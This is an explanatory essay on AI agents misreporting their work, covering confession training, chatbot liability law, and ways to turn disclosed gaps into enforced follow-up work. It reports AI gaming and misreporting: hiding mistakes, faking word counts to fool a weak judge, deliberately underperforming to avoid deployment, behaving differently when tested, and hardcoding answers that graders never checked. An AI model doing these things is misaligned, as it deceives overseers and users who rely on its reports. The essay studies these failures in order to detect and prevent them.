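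GPT-6 Astra seems to have reversed that rise. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI made changes throughout Astra's training, including to its grading, so the improvement can't be credited to rewarding admissions. In the simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra also wrote about being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which makes good behavior in tests harder to interpret.

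The problem has not gone away. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the month OpenAI released Astra, it also disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### Confession training

In December 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, which rewards honesty separately from the task. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult decisions.

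A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The main answer keeps its reward even if the confession admits that the model cheated to get it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained.

The judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the "path of least resistance". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them brings more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But if the model can point to the line where it cheated, the judge will probably confirm the admission more than half the time, so telling the truth brings more reward than lying.

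OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all the model's answers, rather than only those where it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in half of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehavior.

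In the word-count experiment, the researchers deliberately had both outputs graded by a weak judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer wrong counts. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model almost always admitted that it had missed the required counts. In the chef example, it noted that it had labeled the sentences but that the first one did not appear to have 12 words.

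Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a slightly improved version of the training. They had a model sort each confession into one of five categories, based on the confession's statements about a particular bad behavior. The invented examples come from the 40-file review.

| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Says that the behavior made the answer fail an objective | "I did not review all 40 files, because I skipped 15." |
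| Mentions the behavior without saying that an objective failed | "Objective met. Uncertainty: I did not open 15 files." |
| Is unsure whether it happened | "I may not have opened every file." |
| Does not mention it | "The report is clear and well organized." |
| Denies it | "I opened all 40 files." |

When the model had misbehaved, only the first category counted as a good confession. Training moved many confessions into that category, mostly from the "unsure" one. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because its confessions were already mostly correct.

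In one test, by contrast, fewer of the model's confessions fell into the first category after training. The model learned in this test that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the borderline cases, it admitted which of its submitted answers were wrong but left out the more serious problem, that it had answered wrongly to stay below the limit.

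### Why a confession leaves the answer as it was

OpenAI is clear about the limits of the method: confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". The illustrative model shows why. If an honest confession earns *c* whatever the agent did beforehand, the rewards become

working: *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *k* + *c*

admitting at once: *a* + *c*

concealing: 1 − *q*(1 + *L*) + *c*

Every option gains the same amount, *c*, so the agent's best choice doesn't change. In the third row of the earlier table, working earned 0.48 and concealing 0.60. With *c* at 0.5, they earn 0.98 and 1.10. The agent still hides the gap in its main answer and then describes it accurately in the confession.

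This is also an advantage, because a generous reward for the confession doesn't change what the agent gains from finishing the work. If the reward is instead for admitting a gap in the main answer, it can tempt the agent to stop early. The developer therefore gets a more honest account without rewarding the agent for doing less work. But a user who receives only the chef's letter still sees the false counts, so someone has to read the confession and act on it.

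If developers used confessions in training to penalize the main answers, models would again have an incentive to hide. OpenAI suggests using confessions mainly to monitor and diagnose models. Barak and colleagues also say they want other methods that improve the main answers.

Confessions might become more useful if chains of thought become harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra's did. In tests of the original method, confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. But in an early comparison by Barak and colleagues, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because many of the tests concerned subtle influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing. Confessions also follow a fixed form, so they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

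### Doubts about confession training

Critics question whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterward. OpenAI's researchers examined failed confessions from before and after the training and found confusion or ambiguous instructions, but no deliberate omissions. If the original model was not lying, the training may have taught it to check its work more thoroughly.

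The training may also have taught the model to write longer confessions. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and that false confessions rose slightly on some tests. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing a model exploiting a grader that rewards caveats. Length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the final tests used a different judge that looked for one specific behavior. A more thorough confession helps someone decide which files to recheck, whether or not honesty is the reason for it.

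A more serious objection is that the judge can barely detect some misbehavior. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the judge notices a subtle form of cheating on its own, and a 5% chance that it misunderstands an honest explanation and marks it as inaccurate. The model is then 50 times less likely to lose its reward by staying silent than by explaining honestly. It would do best to confess only a few small, easily checked faults. The result would be a limitation list like the one GLM-5.2 wrote in the research benchmark, which named five weaknesses but left out the fatal one.

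One proposed remedy is to give the model a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault it accurately admits. OpenAI's researchers have said that they are giving the judge more computing power and penalizing omissions heavily. Both measures should help when the judge can understand a fault once the model points it out, but less so when even an honest explanation is hard to verify.

A small independent reproduction on the word-count task with Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, partly agreed with OpenAI's results. Confessions became more truthful over 100 training steps, but the answers hardly improved. Full compliance was 5% before training and 10% after, each measured on 64 new attempts. The reproduction was not a full test of OpenAI's argument. The small model didn't discover the trick with the labels, so the instructions had to ask for a word count after each sentence. The program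 that counted the words also scored the confessions, so the reproduction didn't test whether the model would learn to fool a weak judge.

In the reproduction, the model's confessions stayed honest when the instructions said that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against the model's score. But when the instructions told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

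Most of the wrong confessions from models without this training disappeared when the prompt made them number every word before reporting. Apparently they had been reporting on sentences without counting the words. An accurate caveat can itself require work, and a model that skips the check may not know what to disclose.

Honesty may not need a separate output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which training models to be more honest in ordinary chat also improved their reports about themselves. Attempts in the same project to create a special channel for honest answers did no better. *Split Personality Training* itself puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that task. Confession training adjusts the same weights that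 produce the main answer, so it could in theory affect performance, for better or worse.

Models can also confess to too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without being trained to. But if a model admits to faults whether or not it has them, a reader learns as little from its confessions as from a general warning.

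The subject of the question also seems to matter. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behavior from an abstract description of a situation. Their direct answers had almost no relationship to what they did (a correlation of 0.04), and they understated their harmful behavior. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior raised the correlation only to 0.22. A confession, by contrast, concerns one answer the model has just given, with the whole record still in its context. Asking "Which of the 40 files did you not open?" is therefore likely to get a more useful reply than asking "Do you ever skip files?"

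## When a warning discharges a legal duty and when it does not

A disclosure can describe a fault accurately without fixing it. Product-safety law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because printing a warning usually costs a manufacturer less than redesigning the product.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in 1998 as a summary of US law. *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the new rules, explains that in most cases about a dangerous design, the injured person has to show that a safer, reasonable alternative was available at the time of sale. If one was, a warning on the more dangerous design generally does not excuse the manufacturer. The Restatement's commentary reasons that warnings may not reach users, and that users who see them may be inattentive or have little motivation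 to follow them. The experiments on general warnings about AI fit that view, since the warnings rarely changed behavior much.

The previous Restatement gave warnings more weight. It let a seller assume that people would read and heed them, and it did not treat a product as defective if it was safe for anyone who did. Neither version binds the courts. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the newer version, although some of that version's principles influenced the ruling. Courts have also not settled how far product law covers a chatbot's answers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) mentions suits against AI companies over alleged harm to mental health, most of which use product-liability arguments.

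### Design first, then safeguards, then warnings

The Restatement compares design with warnings. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, adds a step between them. A manufacturer first tries to make the design itself safe, then adds protective measures, and only then provides safety information, such as warnings, and training where appropriate. For example, a connector that can't fit the wrong tube removes a hazard, an alarm guards against one, and a label warns the nurse about one. A device may well need all three.

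The same order applies to the airline in an earlier example. If the airline knows that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong, it could make the chatbot show the official policy instead of composing its own version. It could also have a program check every deadline before the customer sees it. A notice warning customers about wrong deadlines would then cover only the errors that remained.

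### An airline that answered for its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the lower fare.

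In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
- its statement was misleading;
- it had been careless in making the statement;
- relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss.

The tribunal based the duty on the relationship between a company and its customer. It called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

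Air Canada was not excused for its chatbot's wrong answer just because the right one was a click away. However, the case did not test a disclaimer. The decision mentions no warning about the chatbot's errors, and the airline's contract defense failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

### A reader who had seen the warnings

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court gave weight to warnings. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost before trial.

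Tedone (2026) gives three independent reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages.

On the first point, the court relied partly on the "repeated disclaimers" Riehl had received. But he had much more warning than a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. He knew from experience that it produces fabricated information. According to AEI, a US think tank, he had also received messages from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Those messages were specific enough to show that the summary could not be based on the document. ABA Journal reports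 that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claims were false, and never published them. The ruling therefore shows little about what a general warning alone would achieve with a reader who believed the answer.

The court's second reason was that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be negligent. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce invented answers, and Walters did not try to rebut this. He also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, much like a plaintiff who calls a product dangerous but can't point to a safer design. He argued instead that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

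| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |
| Who sued | The customer who read the answer | The person the answer was about |
| Basis of the company's duty | Its relationship with a customer | The law on publishing false statements about someone |
| What the reader knew | Had no reason to doubt the answer | Had seen warnings and knew ChatGPT invents things |
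| What the reader did | Bought two flights | Found the error and published nothing |
| Result | Airline liable | OpenAI not liable |

The two decisions are compatible because the cases differ in so many ways. Goldman considers the claim in *Walters* so weak that the ruling offers only limited lessons, and remarks that if disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims, there would be no point in bringing such claims. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight once people trust AI more. A case would be harder if the user believed the answer and was harmed. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports such a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

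### German rulings on what users already know

In May 2026, two German courts rejected a related defense, that people know AI makes mistakes and will check. In the first case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. The company's chatbot had described both as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. The company argued that consumers know chatbots are unreliable and would also look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were correct.

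The Higher Regional Court of Hamm found no basis for assuming that consumers think every chatbot answer needs a fact check. It said that many consumers especially trust such answers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbot answers.

The court cited no evidence for its claim about trust, and the claim may be too simple, since the database students followed their tutor's advice without trusting chatbots much. But their behavior supports the court's conclusion, because the test for misleading advertising under German law is whether a statement could influence a customer's decision, and distrustful customers can be influenced too.

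After the complaint, the company told the chatbot to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court held the company directly responsible for the chatbot's statements. It added that the company should have prevented the error even under the more lenient rules the company preferred. The question was predictable and the fix was easy, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch. Walters never identified the precaution that OpenAI had missed, whereas this company's own fix showed what it could have done. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the company could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

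The other case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. They had wrongly associated a publishing house with fraud and with dubious companies, although none of the pages they linked to connected it with those companies. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction. It held that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if others could disprove it through further research. It also pointed out that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that Google will appeal.

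Neither court ruled on an explicit warning. The cosmetic company relied on what consumers supposedly knew already, and the Munich court noted that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning would have answered that criticism, but it might not have changed the result, because the overviews opened with "Yes" and advised readers what to do about the supposed fraud, which is hard to read as anything but a statement of fact. The publisher was also in a worse position than a user who sees a warning, because the user can check the answer but the publisher could not make other people check it.

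### Lawyers who file invented citations

A lawyer who uses a chatbot is the kind of user that general warnings are meant for, because lawyers have the training and the databases to check what it says. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, treating this as a failure of professional verification rather than an excusable fault in the tool.

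In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were made up. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He said he had not known that such systems often invent legal sources. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it comes from.

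ChatGPT's notice to check its answers may help OpenAI if a lawyer complains about an invented case. But the lawyer can't pass the risk on by printing the same notice at the top of a brief. In US federal courts, for example, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so a warning that some citations may be wrong would amount to admitting that the inquiry was incomplete.

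### The EU's AI Act

Disclosure is part of the work that the EU's AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. A provider meets this requirement by writing accurate and complete instructions.

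Other articles require work that the list can't replace. Article 9 uses nearly the same order as ISO 14971. The provider has to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate. It also has to give information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that use the system. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants with certain accents too low. Telling recruiters this would meet part of Article 13, but a recruiter who sees only the final ranking and has ten seconds per applicant can't do much with the warning.

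The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Under that agreement, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can face claims under other laws in the meantime. The Munich court found that the Act did not displace the publisher's claim under German law.

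### Shifting a risk and meeting a duty

A warning can defeat a claim even if the company took too little care. If Air Canada's chatbot had added, "I often get refund rules wrong, so follow the bereavement page instead," a tribunal might have found it unreasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot and dismissed the claim. The warning would have shifted the cost of the error to the customer, but the airline would still have failed in its duty to take reasonable care, because it was giving customers a wrong rule that it could have corrected.

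Shifting a risk in this way is easiest to defend when the warning is specific and the reader can act on it. Riehl could tell that ChatGPT had not read the complaint, and he was able to find out the truth. Shifting the risk is harder to defend when the company could cheaply have fixed the problem, as in Hamm, or when the company offers the tool to save people the effort of checking.

Legislators may also limit defenses. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that the injured person was partly at fault, so whether a user ignored a clear warning could matter.

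A warning also has less force against people who never received it. If the agent in the 40-file review reports that it did not open the 15 files in the billing folder, the company that ordered the review can have those files checked or knowingly accept the gap. Suppose it releases the code anyway, and a flaw in one of those files exposes customers' card numbers. The agent's note might protect the agent's developer from a complaint by the company, but it would not protect the company from complaints by its customers, who never saw the note and could not have read the files themselves.

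## How a disclosure can create an obligation to finish the work

The agent's note about the billing folder was accurate, but it didn't assign anyone to read the 15 files or make the release conditional on someone reading them. A disclosure needs more than an accurate description of the gap to lead to the missing work.

A full entry has six parts:

| Part | Question it answers | What can go wrong without it |
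|---|---|---|
| Gap | What is missing? | Nobody can find the work |
| Conclusion affected | Which statement or decision depends on it? | Readers go on trusting the conclusion |
| Owner | Who has to close it? | Everyone assumes that someone else will |
| Deadline or trigger | By what date, or before what event? | The gap stays open indefinitely |
| Closing condition | Which check has to pass? | The word "done" is enough to close it |
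| Consequence | What happens if it is still open by then? | The deadline passes and nothing changes |

The remark that "some files may warrant further review" provides none of these. The exact note identifies the gap, but the reader has to supply the rest.

Airlines, drug companies and programmers all keep lists of unfinished work, but they enforce them very differently.

| | Aircraft defects | Required drug studies | TODO comments in code |
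|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The airline, with duties set out by job title | The company that holds the approval | Often nobody |
| Deadline | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days | A schedule for each study | Usually none |
| Closing condition | Someone repairs the item | The regulator accepts the final report | Someone deletes the comment |
| If it stays open | The aircraft may not fly | The regulator may take action | Nothing happens automatically |

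### Aircraft that fly with known defects

A plane doesn't need a working landing light for a daytime flight. Each airline therefore has a minimum equipment list, which sets out which items may be out of service, for how long and under what conditions. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains how airlines write and use these lists. If an item matters for airworthiness and isn't on the list, it has to work before the plane takes off.

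Most items fall into a category with a repair limit of 3, 10 or 120 days, and the rest have their own limits. The count starts the day after someone records the fault. If a mechanic records a fault in the 3-day category at 10 a.m. on January 26, the airline has until the end of January 29 to repair it. After that, the aircraft may not fly until the airline has repaired the fault. An airline can extend a 3-day or 10-day limit once on its own authority, by no more than the original period, but it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can take this privilege away from an airline that abuses it.

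The FAA also rejects vague conditions. An airline may not write that an item can be out of service "as required by 14 CFR", the US aviation rules, because the crew would have to work out what the rules require. For equipment that measures distance to a ground station, the guidance gives the acceptable wording "May be inoperative provided flight remains below FL 240", or about 24,000 feet, which a pilot can check on the altimeter.

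Open items also appear on the dispatch release, which sets the conditions for a particular flight, so the people planning the route and fuel can allow for them.

These rules need to be enforced. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010) found that American's open deferrals rose from an average of 298 a day in 2004 to 394 a day in early 2008, or from 0.42 to 0.60 per aircraft. By November 2009 the rate was back to 0.42. From January 2007, the airline reported at least 13 cases in which it had misused the list, including one where it deferred work on a navigation component that wasn't on it. FAA inspectors counted the deferrals but didn't look into which parts they involved or why the work was deferred. They also went almost seven years between inspections of how the airline managed its list.

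The audit is old, and it counts open deferrals, not missed deadlines. A higher count can mean that mechanics deferred more repairs or that each repair took longer. But the audit shows that an airline could have a deadline on every item and still build a larger backlog, because the rules set no limit on the number of items.

Strict deadlines also create pressure for exceptions. Airbus' *Closing MEL Items* reports that airlines have made more requests every year since 2021 to fly outside the limits of the manufacturer's master list, partly because parts have been hard to get. Airbus grants such a request only if a safety analysis supports it, and the airline also needs permission from its national authority.

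### Drug studies that companies owe after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug while some questions about it are still unanswered. It can then require the company to run another study, for example to look into a serious side effect or test the drug in children. Companies also agree in writing to some studies that the law doesn't require.

FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the status of both kinds in September 2024. By then, companies had had six to seven years to complete the studies set in fiscal year 2018.

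| Status in September 2024 | Required by law | Agreed in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Released from the obligation | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Behind schedule | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Final report submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not due to start yet | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Companies fulfilled the studies they had agreed to about twice as often as the ones the law required. The difference probably has more to do with the kinds of studies than with the force of law. Pediatric trials, which companies may postpone until they have safety data from adults, made up 252 of the 489 required studies that were open and off schedule in September 2024. Still, a legal duty with a deadline was not enough to get most of the required studies finished in six years.

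An aircraft with an expired item may not fly, but when a company misses a deadline, FDA decides whether to act, and the company can argue that it had good cause. Companies must also report their progress each year, but 101 of the 750 status reports due in fiscal year 2024 had not arrived by the end of the year.

FDA's record-keeping is stricter than its enforcement. When a company sends in its final report, FDA lists the study as "submitted", and changes that to "fulfilled" only after confirming in writing that the company has met its obligation. An agent's claim that its work is done should likewise count only as a submission until someone else confirms it. FDA also measures delay against the original schedule, even when it has accepted that a study needs more time. The exception is pediatric studies that receive a formal extension, for which FDA does reset the date.

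Adding dates to an old backlog is slow work. A 2007 law required FDA to review all its open studies every year, decide which to revise or drop, and assign start and completion dates. The backlog contained 1,553 studies, and FDA's seventeenth annual review of it used data from late 2024.

### TODO comments and debt in AI-assisted code

Programmers often mark unfinished work with comments that begin with "TODO". The computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so a TODO can stay in working code for years. Software researchers call such a comment self-admitted technical debt, because the programmer admits to taking a shortcut that someone will have to fix later.

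Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for admissions of this kind in AI-assisted code. They collected 6,540 different comments that mentioned AI tools from public Python and JavaScript projects, then searched them for TODO and three similar markers. After removing false matches, they were left with 81 comments that involved AI and admitted a shortcoming.

| What the comment admits | Comments |
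|---|---|
| Poor or temporary design | 33 |
| Unfinished features | 17 |
| Missing or inadequate tests | 17 |
| A known bug | 11 |
| Poor documentation | 3 |

Testing accounted for 21% of these comments, compared with about 2% in an earlier collection of admitted debt that was not specific to AI. With only 81 comments, the exact share is uncertain, but the wording suggests why it might be high. One programmer noted in a TODO that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had come up with a function, and admitted, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". A regex is a pattern for matching text, and this programmer had used one without understanding it. In 34 of the 81 comments, the programmer was unsure about AI-written code and left the checking for later. In another 22, the programmer blamed the AI's code for an actual problem.

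Most of the comments that Al Mujahid and Imran quote name neither an owner nor a date. "TODO: test this Copilot generated code" identifies the gap, but it doesn't specify who should run the test or what should happen if nobody does. The 81 comments are also a small sample of the debt in such code, because they include only problems that someone noticed and marked with one of four words.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how many code problems persist when nobody has to disclose them. They examined 302,579 changes that five AI coding assistants had made to 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each change, attributed the new problems to the assistant, and checked whether those problems were still in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained.

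Age made little difference, as 21.3% of problems less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers were steadily working through their backlogs, far fewer of the older problems should have remained. Developers seem instead to remove a problem early or leave it alone, but this is only a hint because the groups come from different changes and projects.

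About 89% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the problems were real. The other 77.3% were not all repaired, because a problem also counted as gone if someone had deleted the code around it. The figure also isn't a removal rate for TODO comments, since the checkers found these problems whether or not anyone had written them down.

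Two of the examples suggest how much an automatic check might help. In one project, an assistant left an unused variable in a file, and a maintainer removed it the next day in a change titled "Fix TypeScript linting error". Linting is automatic code checking, so a tool had probably flagged the variable. In another project, an assistant used a variable that didn't exist, which made the program fail whenever that code ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The trivial problem may have been fixed sooner because a failed check made it visible.

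### Refusing a report until something changes

AI agents write many notes that resemble TODO comments. In 82.5% of runs, for example, research agents found severe flaws in their own papers and left them in place. Fei and colleagues point out that the same model writes the self-review during the same run, and nothing in the system requires the review to affect the rest of the paper. They suggest that the system could reject the paper until the agent changes the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

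In the building-forecast paper, the agent called its main finding "uninterpretable" in the review but kept the 22.4% improvement in the abstract. A system of this kind would return the paper. The agent could then either retrain the broken network and report the new comparison or remove the 22.4% from the abstract. Both would be acceptable, and the choice matters because the agent can make a more modest claim even when it can't get a better result.

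A third way to get past the block is to delete the criticism from the review. To prevent this, the system would need to keep its own copy of the findings and have a separate reviewer judge whether the revision answers them. That reviewer would need strict instructions, since Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often accepted "documented limitation" as an excuse. The system would also need a rule for agents that run out of time. The agents in this benchmark had fixed limits on time and text, so some would have reached those limits by the time they were blocked. The system could deliver their papers without the disputed claim.

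Blocking works only on flaws that someone has found. Fei and colleagues note that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare with the first. They expect improvement on such gaps to depend on better models.

### Checking claims against the record

For many other failures, the agent's files contain the evidence. In 72.1% of the research runs, the paper described a method that the agent's code didn't carry out, and in 60.5% it made claims that nobody could trace to anything the agent had run. Fei and colleagues argue that the agents already have the ability to catch these failures. The agent wrote both the paper and the files that contradict it, but nothing made it compare the two.

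Their own judging agent, which could open all the files, found 80.7% of the failures that experts had marked in 50 runs. A single call to a model that saw only the transcript found 63.5% and raised more false alarms. The judging agent also had a detailed rubric and had to redo weak analyses, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. But the result is consistent with that of Yang and colleagues, whose detector caught many more false claims when it compared each one with the agent's earlier actions.

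Both tests were about finding the problem after the agent had finished, so they don't show whether an agent would do the missing work if its report were sent back after failing a check.

A good closing condition also names something that has to happen and that the record will show. One agent had to search for the arrangement that gave a quantum computer the fewest errors. The program it delivered contained a real search, but returned an answer stored in advance unless someone turned on a setting, which the grader never did. This submission would pass if the closing condition were "the program includes a search", but not if it were "the search ran during grading and produced the submitted answer".

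### Passing open entries to the next agent

An agent that stops work may leave the entry in a report that the next agent never opens. Airlines deal with this problem when one crew takes over from another. The FAA requires crews to have direct access to the equipment list until takeoff, and asking about it by phone or radio doesn't count. According to Airbus, the crew has to review every open item, confirm that mechanics have carried out any procedure it calls for, and consider what would happen if something else also failed. The captain can refuse the aircraft.

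A similar handover between agents would attach the open entries to the code. Before starting, the next agent would have to accept each entry or send it back with a reason. An agent building on the 40-file review would then learn about the billing folder before it relied on the claim that the code was safe. This handover would be especially useful for agents that delegate, because the main agents in OverclaimBench rarely disclosed what their subagents had left unread.

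This extrapolates from aviation. Fei and colleagues gave each task to one agent in one continuous run, so their data can't show whether a second agent would have fixed the problems the first one left.

### The 40-file caveat as a full entry

Here is the vague remark from the 40-file review again, rewritten with all six parts. Suppose the agent delivers its report on Monday.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
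| Gap | The agent did not open the 15 files in the billing folder. |
| Conclusion affected | "No serious flaws found" applies only to the other 25 files and can't support a release of the billing code. |
| Owner | The lead developer for payments |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. on Thursday, or the release if that comes first |
| Closing condition | The log shows that a reviewer displayed every line of the 15 files, and the reviewer has recorded a finding for each file. |
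| Consequence | The release system leaves out the billing changes, and the report's headline becomes "25 of 40 files reviewed". |

On Tuesday, the lead developer gives the entry to a second agent, which soon reports that it has finished. A program checks the log against the closing condition and finds that the agent displayed 14 files in full but only the first 200 lines of the last file, so the entry stays open. The agent reads the rest and discovers that the refund function never checks whether the person asking for a refund placed the order.

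The entry about unread files can now be closed because someone has read them. But the reading revealed a serious flaw in the billing code, so the agent opens a new entry for it. That entry can be closed once a test shows that the program blocks a customer who tries to get a refund on another customer's order. The report's conclusion changes to "40 of 40 files reviewed, one serious flaw open". If the company had recorded the flaw under the original entry, someone might have closed that entry once the files were read, with the flaw still unfixed.

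Suppose nobody reads the files by Thursday. At 5 p.m. the release system blocks the billing changes but lets everything else go out. The lead developer can request one extension, no longer than the original period, from someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date. The list still shows Thursday as the original deadline. If the company wants to release the unread code anyway, a named manager has to approve it, and the entry stays open.

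Holding back the code also protects the customers, who never see the agent's report. But if the 15 files turn out to be harmless, the company has delayed its billing changes for nothing. That risk is a good reason to hold back only the part of the release that depends on the gap.

### Whether agents would list fewer gaps

An agent that has to work on every gap it lists may stop listing them. If its grader rewards reports that look complete, it already has a reason to conceal unfinished work, and this obligation would add another. People react this way too. New Zealand's aviation regulator (CAA, 2018) describes visible aircraft defects that were missing from technical logs, and planes that arrived for maintenance with several unrecorded faults.

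A program can list gaps like unread files without relying on the agent's honesty, by comparing the 40 files in the request with the ones in the log. The agent then saves no work by keeping quiet about them. The rule for aircraft equipment suggests another safeguard. Any part that isn't on the list has to work, so leaving a broken part off doesn't make the flight legal. A company could likewise assume that the agent claims to have read every file it doesn't list as unread. If the agent left out the unread billing folder, it would then be making a false statement that the log could disprove.

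Neither safeguard helps much with an experiment that nobody thought to run. The log doesn't list the experiments it should contain, so someone has to report the gap. An agent that always has to close the gaps it reports has a reason to stay silent, while one that can always pass them to another agent has a reason to stop early. A compromise would be to send a gap back to the agent that reported it only if that agent could have closed it with the time and tools it had left.

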